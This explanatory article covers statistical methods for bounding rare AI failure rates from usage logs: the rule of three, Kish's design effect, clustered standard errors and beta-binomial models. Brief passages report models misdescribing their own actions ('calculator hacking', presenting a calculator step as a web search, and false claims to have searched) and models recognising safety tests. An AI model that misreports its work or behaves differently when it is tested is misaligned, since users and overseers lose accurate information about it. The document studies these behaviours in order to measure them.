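# Clustered use and the effective sample size of AI usage logs

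## Usage logs as evidence about rare failures

A usage log is the stored record of sessions between a deployed AI system and its users. A session, the unit developers usually count in, is one conversation with a chatbot or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor). A failure is an output that shows the undesired behaviour being counted, such as instructions for making a poison gas or a false claim to have run a search. The harm a failure does depends on the context. Bad advice about a sauce does little harm, but bad advice to a suicidal user, or to someone trying to help an unconscious relative, could lead to a death. High-stakes contexts are situations in which a failure would do serious harm.

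A million logged sessions with no known failures can be good evidence that failures are very rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the sessions are. Because sessions share users, prompts, products and time periods, a million of them may provide far fewer than a million separate pieces of evidence. The effective sample size of a log is the number of independent sessions that would give the same precision as the sessions in it.

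### Why developers look to real use

Safety tests can miss failures that occur in deployment, partly because the tests are much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that reliably refuses harmful requests, except that about one prompt in every hundred million will probably get it to comply. A million test prompts would most likely include none of these, while ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred.

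Models also choose their answers partly at random, so a prompt that got a safe answer in testing may get a harmful one on its five-thousandth use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that in many cases a "safe" model gives harmful outputs too rarely for ordinary tests to catch, but often enough to occur at the scale of deployment.

The other part of the reason is that somebody has to write or pick the test prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists the consequences: tests cover only the harms their designers thought of, they lean towards contexts that caused trouble before, and models can often recognise them as tests. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, that gives little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*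 (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

Real use can also reveal failures that no test designer anticipated. One is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents the step to the user as a web search. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that replaying old conversations with the new model, a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation, would have exposed it before release. They later measured it at about 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic. At that rate, a random sample of a thousand conversations would contain no instances about 70 percent of the time, so even a tester who knew what to look for would need a much larger sample to be likely to find one.

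### The rule of three

Suppose each session in a log either contains a failure or is clean, and the probability of a failure, p, is the same for every session. Suppose also that the sessions are independent, so knowing how one turned out doesn't help predict another. One session is clean with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so two sessions are both clean with probability (1 − p)², and a log of n sessions is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

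The number of failures in n such sessions follows the binomial distribution, with an average of np failures. The chance of exactly k failures is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n sessions fail, and k = 0 for the clean log.

No finite run of clean sessions proves that p is zero. A large p, however, would have made a long clean run unlikely, so there is some value of p beyond which the record becomes hard to believe. The usual convention puts the line where a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

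(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Surgeons were then publishing series of keyhole operations with no deaths and sometimes no complications. The paper took the rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" (1983) and applied it to published reports in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the report, the results were compatible with such an injury in up to 4 of every 1,000 operations, or in up to 12 of every 100.

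The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the approximation is good by n = 30. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that 29 clean trials put the rate below 10 percent, 299 below 1 percent and 2,995 below 0.1 percent. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many sessions. A million clean sessions bound the rate at 3 per million.

The same formula, run forwards, gives a feel for what a clean million can and cannot rule out.

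| True failure rate | Chance that a million independent sessions are all clean |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 per million | 37% |
| 3 per million | 5% |
| 5 per million | 0.7% |
| 10 per million | 0.005% |

"95 percent confidence" has a narrower meaning here than in conversation. For software, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the chance of passing every test would be no more than 5 percent. This describes how often the procedure misleads. To claim a 95 percent probability that this particular system fails less than three times in a million, we would also need a view, held before the sessions came in, of which failure rates were plausible.

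The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. A developer who has seen no failures in a million sessions cannot exclude a rate of three per million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion sessions, but the true number could also be 30, or none. *R-BED* warns against reading the bound as a measurement, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that a 95 percent upper limit, chosen out of caution, may backfire if someone later uses it in a calculation as the actual rate.

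### Four premises

The algebra is beyond dispute, but applying the formula to a particular log needs justification, and it helps to write that step out as an argument.

1. Each session was a real chance for the failure to occur.
2. The sessions were independent.
3. Future use will resemble the logged use.
4. If a failure had occurred, somebody would have noticed it.

If these premises hold, a log of n sessions with no recorded failures supports 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in future use is below 3/n. Any of the premises can fail, and each has a familiar counterpart outside computing.

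Many sessions in a usage log give the model no opportunity to fail in the way being studied. A model cannot mishandle a suicidal user in a conversation about spreadsheets, for example. Suppose that 500 sessions in a million involve a suicidal user, and that the model handled all 500 well. The rule of three then bounds the failure rate in those sessions at 3/500, or 0.6 percent. The figure of 3 per million sessions is still correct, since 0.6 percent of 500 is three, but it makes the model sound two thousand times safer for suicidal users than the log can show.

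If six people eat from one pot of wild mushroom stew and nobody falls ill, that is one test of the mushrooms, or not much more than one. The six outcomes are not independent, because whatever was in the pot was on all six plates.

A chatbot whose logs show no failures over one period may still fail later, even if the model stays the same, because the conditions of its use can change. Williams and colleagues list several sources of such change, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools and seasonal swings in what people ask. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume, for their forecasts, that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

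A log with no recorded failures is evidence of a low failure rate only if failures would have been noticed. No human reads a million sessions, so developers use automated graders, which are often language models. If a grader catches only half of all failures, at random, a million sessions with no flagged failures bound the true rate at 6 per million instead of 3, which is tolerable. A grader that always misses one type of failure is much worse, because no number of sessions without flagged failures can bound the rate of that type. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that every true failure have some minimum chance of being checked against the correct label.

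Effective sample size concerns the second and third premises. When a few users, prompts or events account for much of the traffic in a log, the log contains less independent evidence than its length suggests. It is also a poorer guide to next year's traffic, when other users, prompts and events will dominate.

Of the two, independence is the one that recent work on AI testing tends to take as given. Li and colleagues relax the other assumptions in their method for determining when a developer has tested enough. The method tolerates imperfect graders and a gap between the tasks in the test and those in deployment. It even lets the tester choose new tasks based on earlier results, provided that the tester knows how much more or less likely each task was in the test than it will be in use. A tester who draws the tasks can know this, but nobody knows it for the sessions in a usage log. When Li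 and colleagues tried the method on records of real coding agents, they drew sessions at random, with replacement, from a pool of 4,961, so independence held by construction.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Suppose a script sends the same prompt to a model a thousand times overnight, perhaps to check that a product still works, and adds a thousand sessions without a failure to the log. By the rule of three, the failure rate would be below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

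Now suppose that the model always fails on 1 percent of the prompts people send and never fails on the rest. A thousand prompts drawn independently from that population would almost certainly expose the problem, since the chance of a clean record is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The script drew only one prompt, which had a 99 percent chance of being harmless, and the other 999 runs could only repeat the result. With n = 1, the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 95 percent, so the thousand sessions rule out almost nothing about the model's failure rate across the prompts people send.

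Repeated runs of the same prompt can still be useful. Because models sample their answers, a prompt has what Jones and colleagues call an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour. They found that many prompts have elicitation probabilities that are below 1 percent but not zero. If the runs are separate samples, a thousand without the behaviour put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the elicitation probability of the script's prompt. The overnight log is therefore good evidence about that prompt but very poor evidence about prompts in general, so it is misleading to quote a total that includes its thousand sessions.

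Between copies and strangers there is a continuum, and Salako and Zhao use a model that covers it. It has two parameters: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance that n runs are all clean is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, a failure does not make the next one more likely, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. With x = 1 percent and n = 1,000, the chance of a clean record is then 1 in 23,000. If λ is 0.9, so that failures come in strings of ten on average, the chance rises to 36 percent, although the system fails just as often in the long run. At λ = 1, the case of the overnight script, it is 99 percent for any n. Salako and Zhao therefore warn that assuming independence can make a reliability claim extremely optimistic, because a badly flawed system may be quite likely to pass a long test. A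 companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that the assumption sometimes matters very little and sometimes matters far too much to ignore, and that which of these happens can depend on small details of the case.

Published safety tests have the same clustering in a milder form. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 answers from each model, but only 90 prompts. If a model had given 9,000 clean answers, the rule of three would bound its failure rate on those 90 prompts at about 1 in 3,000. But if failures concentrate in a few bad prompts, the effective sample size for prompts in general is closer to 90, and the bound is closer to 3.3 percent, a hundred times higher.

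The same paper projects the number of failures in deployment by multiplying query volume by failure rate, and calls this a first approximation that assumes independence. The caution is reasonable, but if the failure rate is fixed, the average number of failures equals volume times rate even when failures cluster. Clustering changes how much the count in any one log is likely to differ from that average, and statisticians measure this change with a ratio of variances called the design effect.

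## Effective sample size and the design effect

Survey organisations faced this problem decades before chatbots existed. Interviewing 1,000 households scattered across a country is expensive, so an organisation may instead choose 50 districts and interview 20 households in each. Neighbours tend to have similar incomes and politics, so the twentieth household in a district adds less information than the first household in a new district. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, named this loss of information and gave formulas for it in his textbook *Survey Sampling* (1965).

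The design effect is the variance of an estimate from a clustered sample divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. Variance measures how much the estimate would vary across repeated samples. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. With a design effect of 2, an estimate from 1,000 clustered interviews is as precise as one from 500 independent interviews.

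Survey designers use these figures to plan their samples. In the first round of the European Social Survey, every country aimed for an effective sample size of 1,500. Only three of the 22 countries (Denmark, Finland and Sweden) had unclustered samples in which everybody had the same chance of selection. The other 19 had to predict their design effects to know how many people to interview.

### Deriving the formula

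For a usage log, the estimate is the observed failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of sessions, n. Each session scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the long-run failure rate, the variance of one score is p(1 − p).

Suppose the log consists of clusters of m sessions each, and sessions in different clusters are independent. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between the scores of two sessions in the same cluster. It is 0 if one session's score doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two scores always agree.

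The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. The n variances contribute np(1 − p). Each session shares its cluster with m − 1 others, and its covariance with each of them is ρp(1 − p). Pairs from different clusters contribute nothing. The variance of the total number of failures is therefore

np(1 − p) + n(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

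Independent sessions would give only np(1 − p), so the design effect is

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Kish reached his formula by intuition. In *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) later used an explicit statistical model to derive a version that also covers unequal weights.

Take a log of a million sessions in clusters of 100, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05:

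DEFF = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

effective sample size = 1,000,000 / 5.95 ≈ 168,000.

A correlation of 0.05 is weak by most standards, but here it reduces the effective sample size to about a sixth of the number of records in the log. Error bars are proportional to the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, so a design effect of 5.95 makes them √5.95, or about 2.4, times as wide.

The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so the effective sample size equals the number of sessions. When ρ is 1, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of clusters, here 10,000. The overnight script's thousand sessions form a single cluster, so their effective sample size is 1 when ρ is 1.

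The formula also limits how much a longer log can add when the number of clusters stays fixed. As each cluster grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ. With 10,000 clusters and a ρ of 0.05, it cannot exceed 200,000, because each cluster is worth at most 20 independent sessions. Additional sessions raise this limit only if they come from new users or new templates.

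The same limit applies to safety and capability tests that ask each question several times. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers per question cut it by half and six by five-ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. In Kish's terms, two answers to the same question have a correlation of 1/3, so unlimited answers to one question give only as much information as three answers to different questions.

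The derivation uses only the average correlation over pairs in a cluster, so the pairs can have different correlations. This matters for clusters that stretch over time. Suppose a user's consecutive sessions have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, so that sessions two apart have a correlation of 0.25. For a user with 100 sessions, the design effect is about 3. An analyst who applied the correlation between neighbouring sessions to every pair would get 50.5.

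### Clusters of unequal size

Real clusters differ in size, and putting the average size into the formula understates the design effect. A cluster of m sessions contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so large clusters contribute far more covariance than their number suggests. Repeating the derivation with a different m for each cluster gives

DEFF = 1 + (Σm² / Σm − 1)ρ,

where both sums run over the clusters. The ratio Σm² / Σm is the size of the cluster that a randomly chosen session belongs to, on average. It exceeds the ordinary average whenever sizes vary, for the same reason that most people live in larger-than-average towns.

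Suppose the million sessions still form 10,000 clusters, but 9,000 of these have 50 sessions each and 1,000 have 550 each. The average size is still 100, but Σm² is now 325 million, so the ratio is 325. With ρ at 0.05, the design effect rises from 5.95 to 17.2, and the effective sample size falls from 168,000 to about 58,000.

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give another form of the correction, which replaces the average size with the sum of the average and the ratio of the variance of the sizes to the average. In the example this is 100 + 22,500/100 = 325, as before. Because the sizes are squared, a few heavy users can reduce the effective size of a log more than thousands of ordinary users.

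### What ρ means for a rare failure

It is tempting to assume that rare failures must be nearly independent, because almost every pair of sessions in a log is clean. To see why this is wrong, let π be the chance that a second session in a cluster fails, given that a first one did. Both sessions in a pair fail with probability pπ. If they were independent the probability would be p², so their covariance is pπ − p². Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives

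ρ = (π − p) / (1 − p).

When p is one in 100,000, the two subtractions of p hardly change anything, so ρ nearly equals π. The correlation therefore depends on how likely the failure is to recur in a place where it has already happened, and the failure's overall rarity has almost no effect.

For example, suppose a small fraction q of clusters are bad, each session in a bad cluster fails with probability e, and sessions in other clusters never fail. The overall failure rate is then qe. If one session fails, its cluster must be bad, so another session in that cluster fails with probability e. Hence π = e, and ρ is close to e however small q is. If each cluster consists of repeated runs of one prompt, e is the elicitation probability of the bad prompts.

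The same log can therefore have very different effective sample sizes for different behaviours. The table compares five hypothetical types of failure, each with an overall rate of 1 in 100,000, in a log of a million sessions in clusters of 100.

| Kind of failure | π | Design effect | Effective sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random slip, equally likely in any session | 0.001% | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Bad clusters trigger it once in 1,000 sessions | 0.1% | 1.1 | 911,000 |
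| Bad clusters trigger it once in 20 sessions | 5% | 5.95 | 168,000 |
| Bad clusters trigger it every second session | 50% | 50.5 | 19,800 |
| Bad clusters trigger it every time | 100% | 100 | 10,000 |

A log of this length contains ten failures on average in every row, but the average describes the lower rows poorly. When bad clusters trigger the failure every second session, one cluster in 50,000 is bad, so 10,000 clusters contain 0.2 bad ones on average. About 82 percent of such logs have no bad cluster and no failures, and most of the others have one bad cluster and around 50 failures. Two developers with identical models and equally long logs could easily report failure rates of zero and 50 per million.

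For rare failures, the design effect is roughly 1 + (m − 1)π, which is the average number of failures in the cluster containing a randomly chosen failure, including that failure. At a design effect of 5.95, 60 recorded failures give a developer about as much evidence about the rate as ten independent failures would.

Sessions can be strongly dependent even when ρ is small. Suppose that a failure occurs once in a million sessions overall, but once in a thousand in a cluster that has already had one. A failure is then a thousand times more likely in that cluster than overall, yet ρ is only 0.001. The design effect is only 1.1 for clusters of 100 sessions, but it rises to 11 for clusters of 10,000, which a popular product's system prompt could easily produce.

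Cameron and Miller describe a well-known economics example of the same arithmetic, from a 1990 paper by Brent Moulton on the earnings of 18,946 American workers. The unexplained parts of earnings had a correlation of only 0.032 between two workers in the same state. But the average state had 387 workers in the data, so the variance of an estimated effect of a state-level variable was 13.3 times what the usual formula gave. For questions about states, the survey was about as informative as a sample of 1,400 independent workers.

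These differences make it risky to reuse a design effect. Lê and co-authors, in a United Nations handbook on household surveys, warn against automatically adopting one survey's design effect for another, because the figure combines several causes. The warning also applies within a single usage log. For example, a developer who measures a design effect of 1.2 for rude answers learns little about the design effect for instructions on making explosives.

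### Clustered standard errors

An analyst can correct for clustering without knowing ρ, as long as the log shows which sessions belong together. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, recommends the standard tool from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, for tests of language models. Let s be the score of a session, s̄ the average score and SE the ordinary standard error. Then

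clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sessions in the same cluster. If two sessions in a cluster are both above the average, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the products cancel out and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

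For counts of failures the calculation is shorter. Let f be the number of failures in a cluster, m its number of sessions and r the observed failure rate of the whole log. Apart from a negligible difference in how SE treats small samples, the formula becomes

clustered SE = (1/n) √ Σ (f − mr)²,

with one term for each cluster.

Suppose a log of a million sessions, in 10,000 clusters of 100, contains 100 failures. The observed rate is 100 per million, and the ordinary standard error is 10 per million. If the failures lie in 100 different clusters, the clustered standard error is also about 10 per million. If they lie in five clusters with 20 failures each, it is 45 per million, and the usual 95 percent interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) widens from 80–120 to 12–188 per million.

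The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors. In the second case it is 20, which gives an effective sample size of 50,000. Kish's formula gives the same value. A failed session shares its cluster with 99 others, 19 of which also failed, so π is 19/99 and the design effect is 1 + 99 × 19/99 = 20.

Miller measured the ratio on three public tests with Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading comprehension tests with several questions per passage. MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems, each translated into many languages, so a cluster is one problem in all its translations. Squaring the ratios gives the last two columns.

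| Test | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Design effect | Effective questions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 108 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 283 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 826 |

The standard errors and ratios are real measurements, but the numbers of questions and clusters appear only in another table of the paper, whose caption describes its models and numbers as fictional. The total effective sizes are therefore less certain than the shares above. The counts fit the measurements at least for MGSM, where the ordinary standard error of 0.86 points is what a model with 75 percent accuracy would have on 2,500 questions. If the counts are right, DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, MGSM's 2,500 to about 710, and RACE-H's 3,498 to about 2,890. MGSM's clusters would contain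 ten questions each, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

Miller concludes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models probably gave confidence intervals that were too narrow for its reading-comprehension tests because it left out the correction. The three ratios can't substitute for the design effect of a usage log, because models fail these tests often and the test designers fixed the clusters in advance.

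An analyst working with a log has to choose the clusters, and clusters that are too small leave out some of the correlation. Cameron and Miller discuss data on American states over several years, where it would be a mistake to treat California in 2009 and California in 2010 as separate clusters, because whatever makes a statistical model's predictions wrong in one year probably affects the next. Similarly, an analyst who treats each user's sessions on each day as a cluster will miss any correlation between that user's sessions on different days. A session can also belong to one user, one template and one news event at the same time. The formula above handles only one of these groupings, so overlapping clusters need separate methods.

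### Too few clusters, too few failures

A clustered standard error is an estimate, and it can be badly wrong. Each cluster contributes one squared deviation, which is a very noisy measure of how much clusters vary. The noise averages out over many clusters but not over a few, and with few clusters the standard error tends to be too small. If the whole log is a single cluster, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, however varied the outcomes, because deviations from an average always add up to zero.

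There is no firm answer to how many clusters are enough. Cameron and Miller say that, for clusters of similar size, "few" can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50, depending on the situation. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) turn this range into a rule in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, where they cite Cameron and Miller for a standard minimum of about 50. They also report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to give a false positive 5 percent of the time do so 8 to 12 percent of the time.

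Clustered standard errors can be unreliable even though most usage logs contain far more than 50 users or templates. *Pitfalls when estimating treatment effects using clustered data* warns that they also tend to be too small when cluster sizes vary a lot, as they do in logs. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, note that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters.

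Rare failures produce this situation because nearly all the information about the rate comes from the clusters that contain failures. The earlier log had 20 failures in each of five bad clusters. If a log of the same length had included only three bad clusters, the estimate would be 60 per million, with an interval from −8 to 128, even though a failure rate can't be negative. With one bad cluster, the estimate would be 20 per million, with an interval from −19 to 59. With no bad clusters, the estimate and the width of the interval would both be zero.

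The interval is narrower when a log happens to include fewer bad clusters. Suppose that logs of this length include one bad cluster on average. About 37 percent of them will then include none, so the estimated rate will be zero and the interval will have zero width. The nominal 95 percent interval can therefore contain the true rate at most 63 percent of the time, even with 10,000 clusters.

Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent terms roughly follow a bell curve, which justifies extending a 95 percent interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known success rate and counted how often each method's interval contained that rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals based on the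 CLT contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. With clustered questions and little data, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals that contained it 95 percent of the time.

Their alternative for clustered data is a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The same model works for failure rates. Its two unknowns are the overall rate θ and a number d that controls how much clusters differ. Each cluster's failure rate is drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), and its sessions then fail independently at that rate. When d is large, every cluster's rate is close to θ, and when d is small, most are close to 0 or 1.

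The variance of the cluster rates in this model is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1). Two sessions in a cluster have nothing in common except its rate, so this variance is also their covariance. Dividing by θ(1 − θ) gives

ρ = 1 / (d + 1).

A ρ of 0.05 corresponds to d = 19. Under the beta-binomial model, the number of failures in a cluster of m sessions has a variance of mθ(1 − θ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where the factor in brackets is Kish's design effect. Unlike the design effect, the model gives a probability for every possible number of failures.

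Bowyer and colleagues fit the model with a Bayesian method. They start from a prior, a distribution describing which values of θ and d are plausible before seeing the data. They draw many pairs of values from the prior and weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed counts. They then resample the pairs in proportion to these weights and take the interval from the resampled values of θ. In their simulations of clustered data, only this method, of those they compared, achieved the right coverage at every sample size. The interval also has a positive width when a test has no failures.

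The simulations differ greatly from usage logs: they use at most 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bowyer and colleagues accept that CLT-based methods work well with thousands of questions. But when failures are rare, the number of sessions is the wrong measure of how much data there is, since a million sessions with three failures are more like a small test than a large one.

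Their priors would also need changing. A uniform prior on the failure rate gives rates below 1 in 100,000 a probability of only 1 in 100,000, so ten thousand draws from it would usually include none. The prior on d is worse, because it gives values of ρ above 0.59 a probability of one half and values of 0.05 or less a probability of about 1 in 180 million. A developer could use priors that spread their weight over much smaller rates and correlations, but with only a handful of failures, the choice of prior would strongly affect the answer.

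Bowyer and colleagues tested some mismatched priors and found that coverage was generally no lower than with the CLT. That is reassuring for ordinary tests, but it doesn't show what happens when the failure rate is one in a million.

A log with no failures provides almost no information about how failures would cluster, so any value of ρ must come from another source. The relevant measure is then the detection-equivalent sample size, which is the number of independent sessions that would have the same chance as the log of containing at least one failure. It can differ from the effective sample size because two patterns of clustering with the same variance can differ in how often they produce a log with no failures.

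Kish's formula, the clustered standard error and the beta-binomial model all assume that the clusters are independent draws from a wider population. Survey organisations can meet this assumption by choosing districts at random, but nobody chooses the users and templates in a usage log that way.

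## What population a usage log is a sample of

A log has no single effective sample size, because the error in a failure rate depends on which users and which period the rate describes. In the earlier example, a log has a million sessions in 10,000 clusters of 100, and five clusters have 20 failures each. If each cluster is one user and the log covers one month, a developer could ask three questions about it.

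The log records all 100 failures that occurred last month, so that count has no sampling error and clustering doesn't affect it.

How often the same users will meet a failure next month can only be estimated. Five users seem to meet a failure in 20 percent of their sessions, and the others almost never do. If they all keep using the model as before, the only source of error is chance in how each user's sessions turned out. A user with 100 sessions and a failure rate r contributes a variance of 100r(1 − r), which is 16 for each of the five and 80 in total. The standard error is √80, or about 9 per million.

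Answering "How often will new users in new circumstances meet one?" involves two more sources of error. The first is that the developer doesn't know how many new users will resemble the five. The clustered standard error of 45 per million allows for this, but it assumes that circumstances stay the same. If they change, the error is larger, and one month's log can't be used to measure how much larger.

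| Rate in question | Standard error (per million) | Effective sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's sessions | 0 | No sampling error |
| Same users, same circumstances | 9 | 1,250,000 |
| New users, same circumstances | 45 | 50,000 |
| New users, new circumstances | Above 45 | Below 50,000 |

The second figure exceeds a million because independent sessions would also vary in which users they came from, and here the users are fixed.

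### Complete counts

*Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) discusses data on all visits to a website. An analyst who compares the average outcome in two groups of those visits knows the difference exactly, so its standard error should be zero. Researchers usually report a positive standard error anyway, which makes sense only if the visits are a random draw from some larger population. Often nobody can say what that population is. The paper recommends choosing the question before the standard error.

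The error falls gradually to zero as a developer grades more of the log. If the graded sessions are a random share f of last month's sessions, the usual variance is multiplied by 1 − f, so grading half of them halves it.

For their study of ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, OpenAI employees and conversations with file attachments. They therefore describe their failure rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

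*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains how to bound an average when part of the population is missing, by filling in the missing values first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Suppose the log of a million sessions, 100 of which failed, covers 90 percent of all traffic. Last month's overall failure rate was between 90 per million, if none of the missing sessions failed, and just over 10 percent, if all of them did. To narrow that range, the developer has to make an assumption about the missing sessions, such as that the logged ones are a random sample of all sessions.

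### Sampling and assignment

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need to adjust depends on how units are sampled into the data and how they are assigned to the treatment under study. Applied to questions that go beyond the log, this means an analyst generally needs to adjust if either process selects whole clusters, but not if both select individual units at random, however strongly outcomes within clusters are correlated. This differs from the common advice to adjust whenever such correlation exists.

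In the paper's first version, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) showed this with an artificial population of 10 million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew 10,000 random samples, each containing about 1 percent of the units. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 95 percent of the time. The clustered standard error was about seven times the ordinary one (0.051 instead of 0.007), so its intervals were much too wide and contained the true effect every time.

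If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the correct standard error would have been the clustered one rather than the ordinary one. The sample could look the same in both cases, so an analyst needs another source of information to determine whether the population of interest includes clusters that the sample lacks.

Development Impact's *When should you cluster standard errors?*, a World Bank blog post, gives the example of a wage study where one referee wants clustering by region, another by industry and a third by age group, since wages may be correlated within each. A study that covers every age group has no reason to cluster by age. By the same reasoning, a developer whose log covers every language a chatbot supports needn't cluster by language, even if failure rates differ greatly between languages. The developer does need to cluster by user if the question is about next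 year, because next year's users will include people who aren't in the log.

A log may also contain a large share of the users of interest. For treatment effects, Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance is then a weighted average of the variance for a fixed set of clusters, with weight q, and the clustered variance, with weight 1 − q. Here q is the share of the population's clusters that are in the sample. The same reasoning works for failure rates. If the 10,000 logged users are half of the population, the variance is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,040. The standard error is therefore 32 per million, between the 9 for the same users and the 45 for new ones.

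When a developer compares two versions of a model, the clustering depends on how the versions were assigned to sessions. If the developer randomizes the version separately for each session, the ordinary standard error is adequate for the difference between the versions in the logged traffic. If each operator (a company or person running many sessions through one product) gets one version for all its sessions, the operators are the clusters. If everyone switches to the new version on the same day, there are only two clusters, before and after, and the developer cannot use any standard error to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the date.

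### Thinning

Thinning can also reduce a log's design effect. The developer grades a small random share of the messages instead of all of them, as Williams and colleagues did when they drew user messages uniformly from ChatGPT's traffic.

Suppose that every user sends 1,000 messages, that the developer grades each reply separately, and that ρ is 0.05. In the full log, each message shares its user with 999 others, so the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. If the developer selects one message in 1,000 at random, a selected message shares its user with only 0.999 other selected messages on average. The design effect is then 1 + 0.999 × 0.05, or about 1.05. For a sampling share f and clusters of m messages, the formula is

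DEFF = 1 + f(m − 1)ρ.

Two messages from the same user are as strongly correlated as before, but the sample contains few such pairs.

Thinning a log can bring its design effect close to 1 without adding information. The next table shows the effect of thinning a log of a million messages from 1,000 of these users, when the log is used to estimate how often new users will encounter a failure.

| Share graded | Messages graded | Design effect | Effective messages |
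|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 50.95 | 19,600 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 6.0 | 16,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1.5 | 6,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 950 |

Grading a tenth of the log keeps 85 percent of the effective sample size, which is worthwhile if grading is expensive. Grading one message in 1,000 makes the ordinary standard error almost correct but leaves less than a twentieth of the effective sample size.

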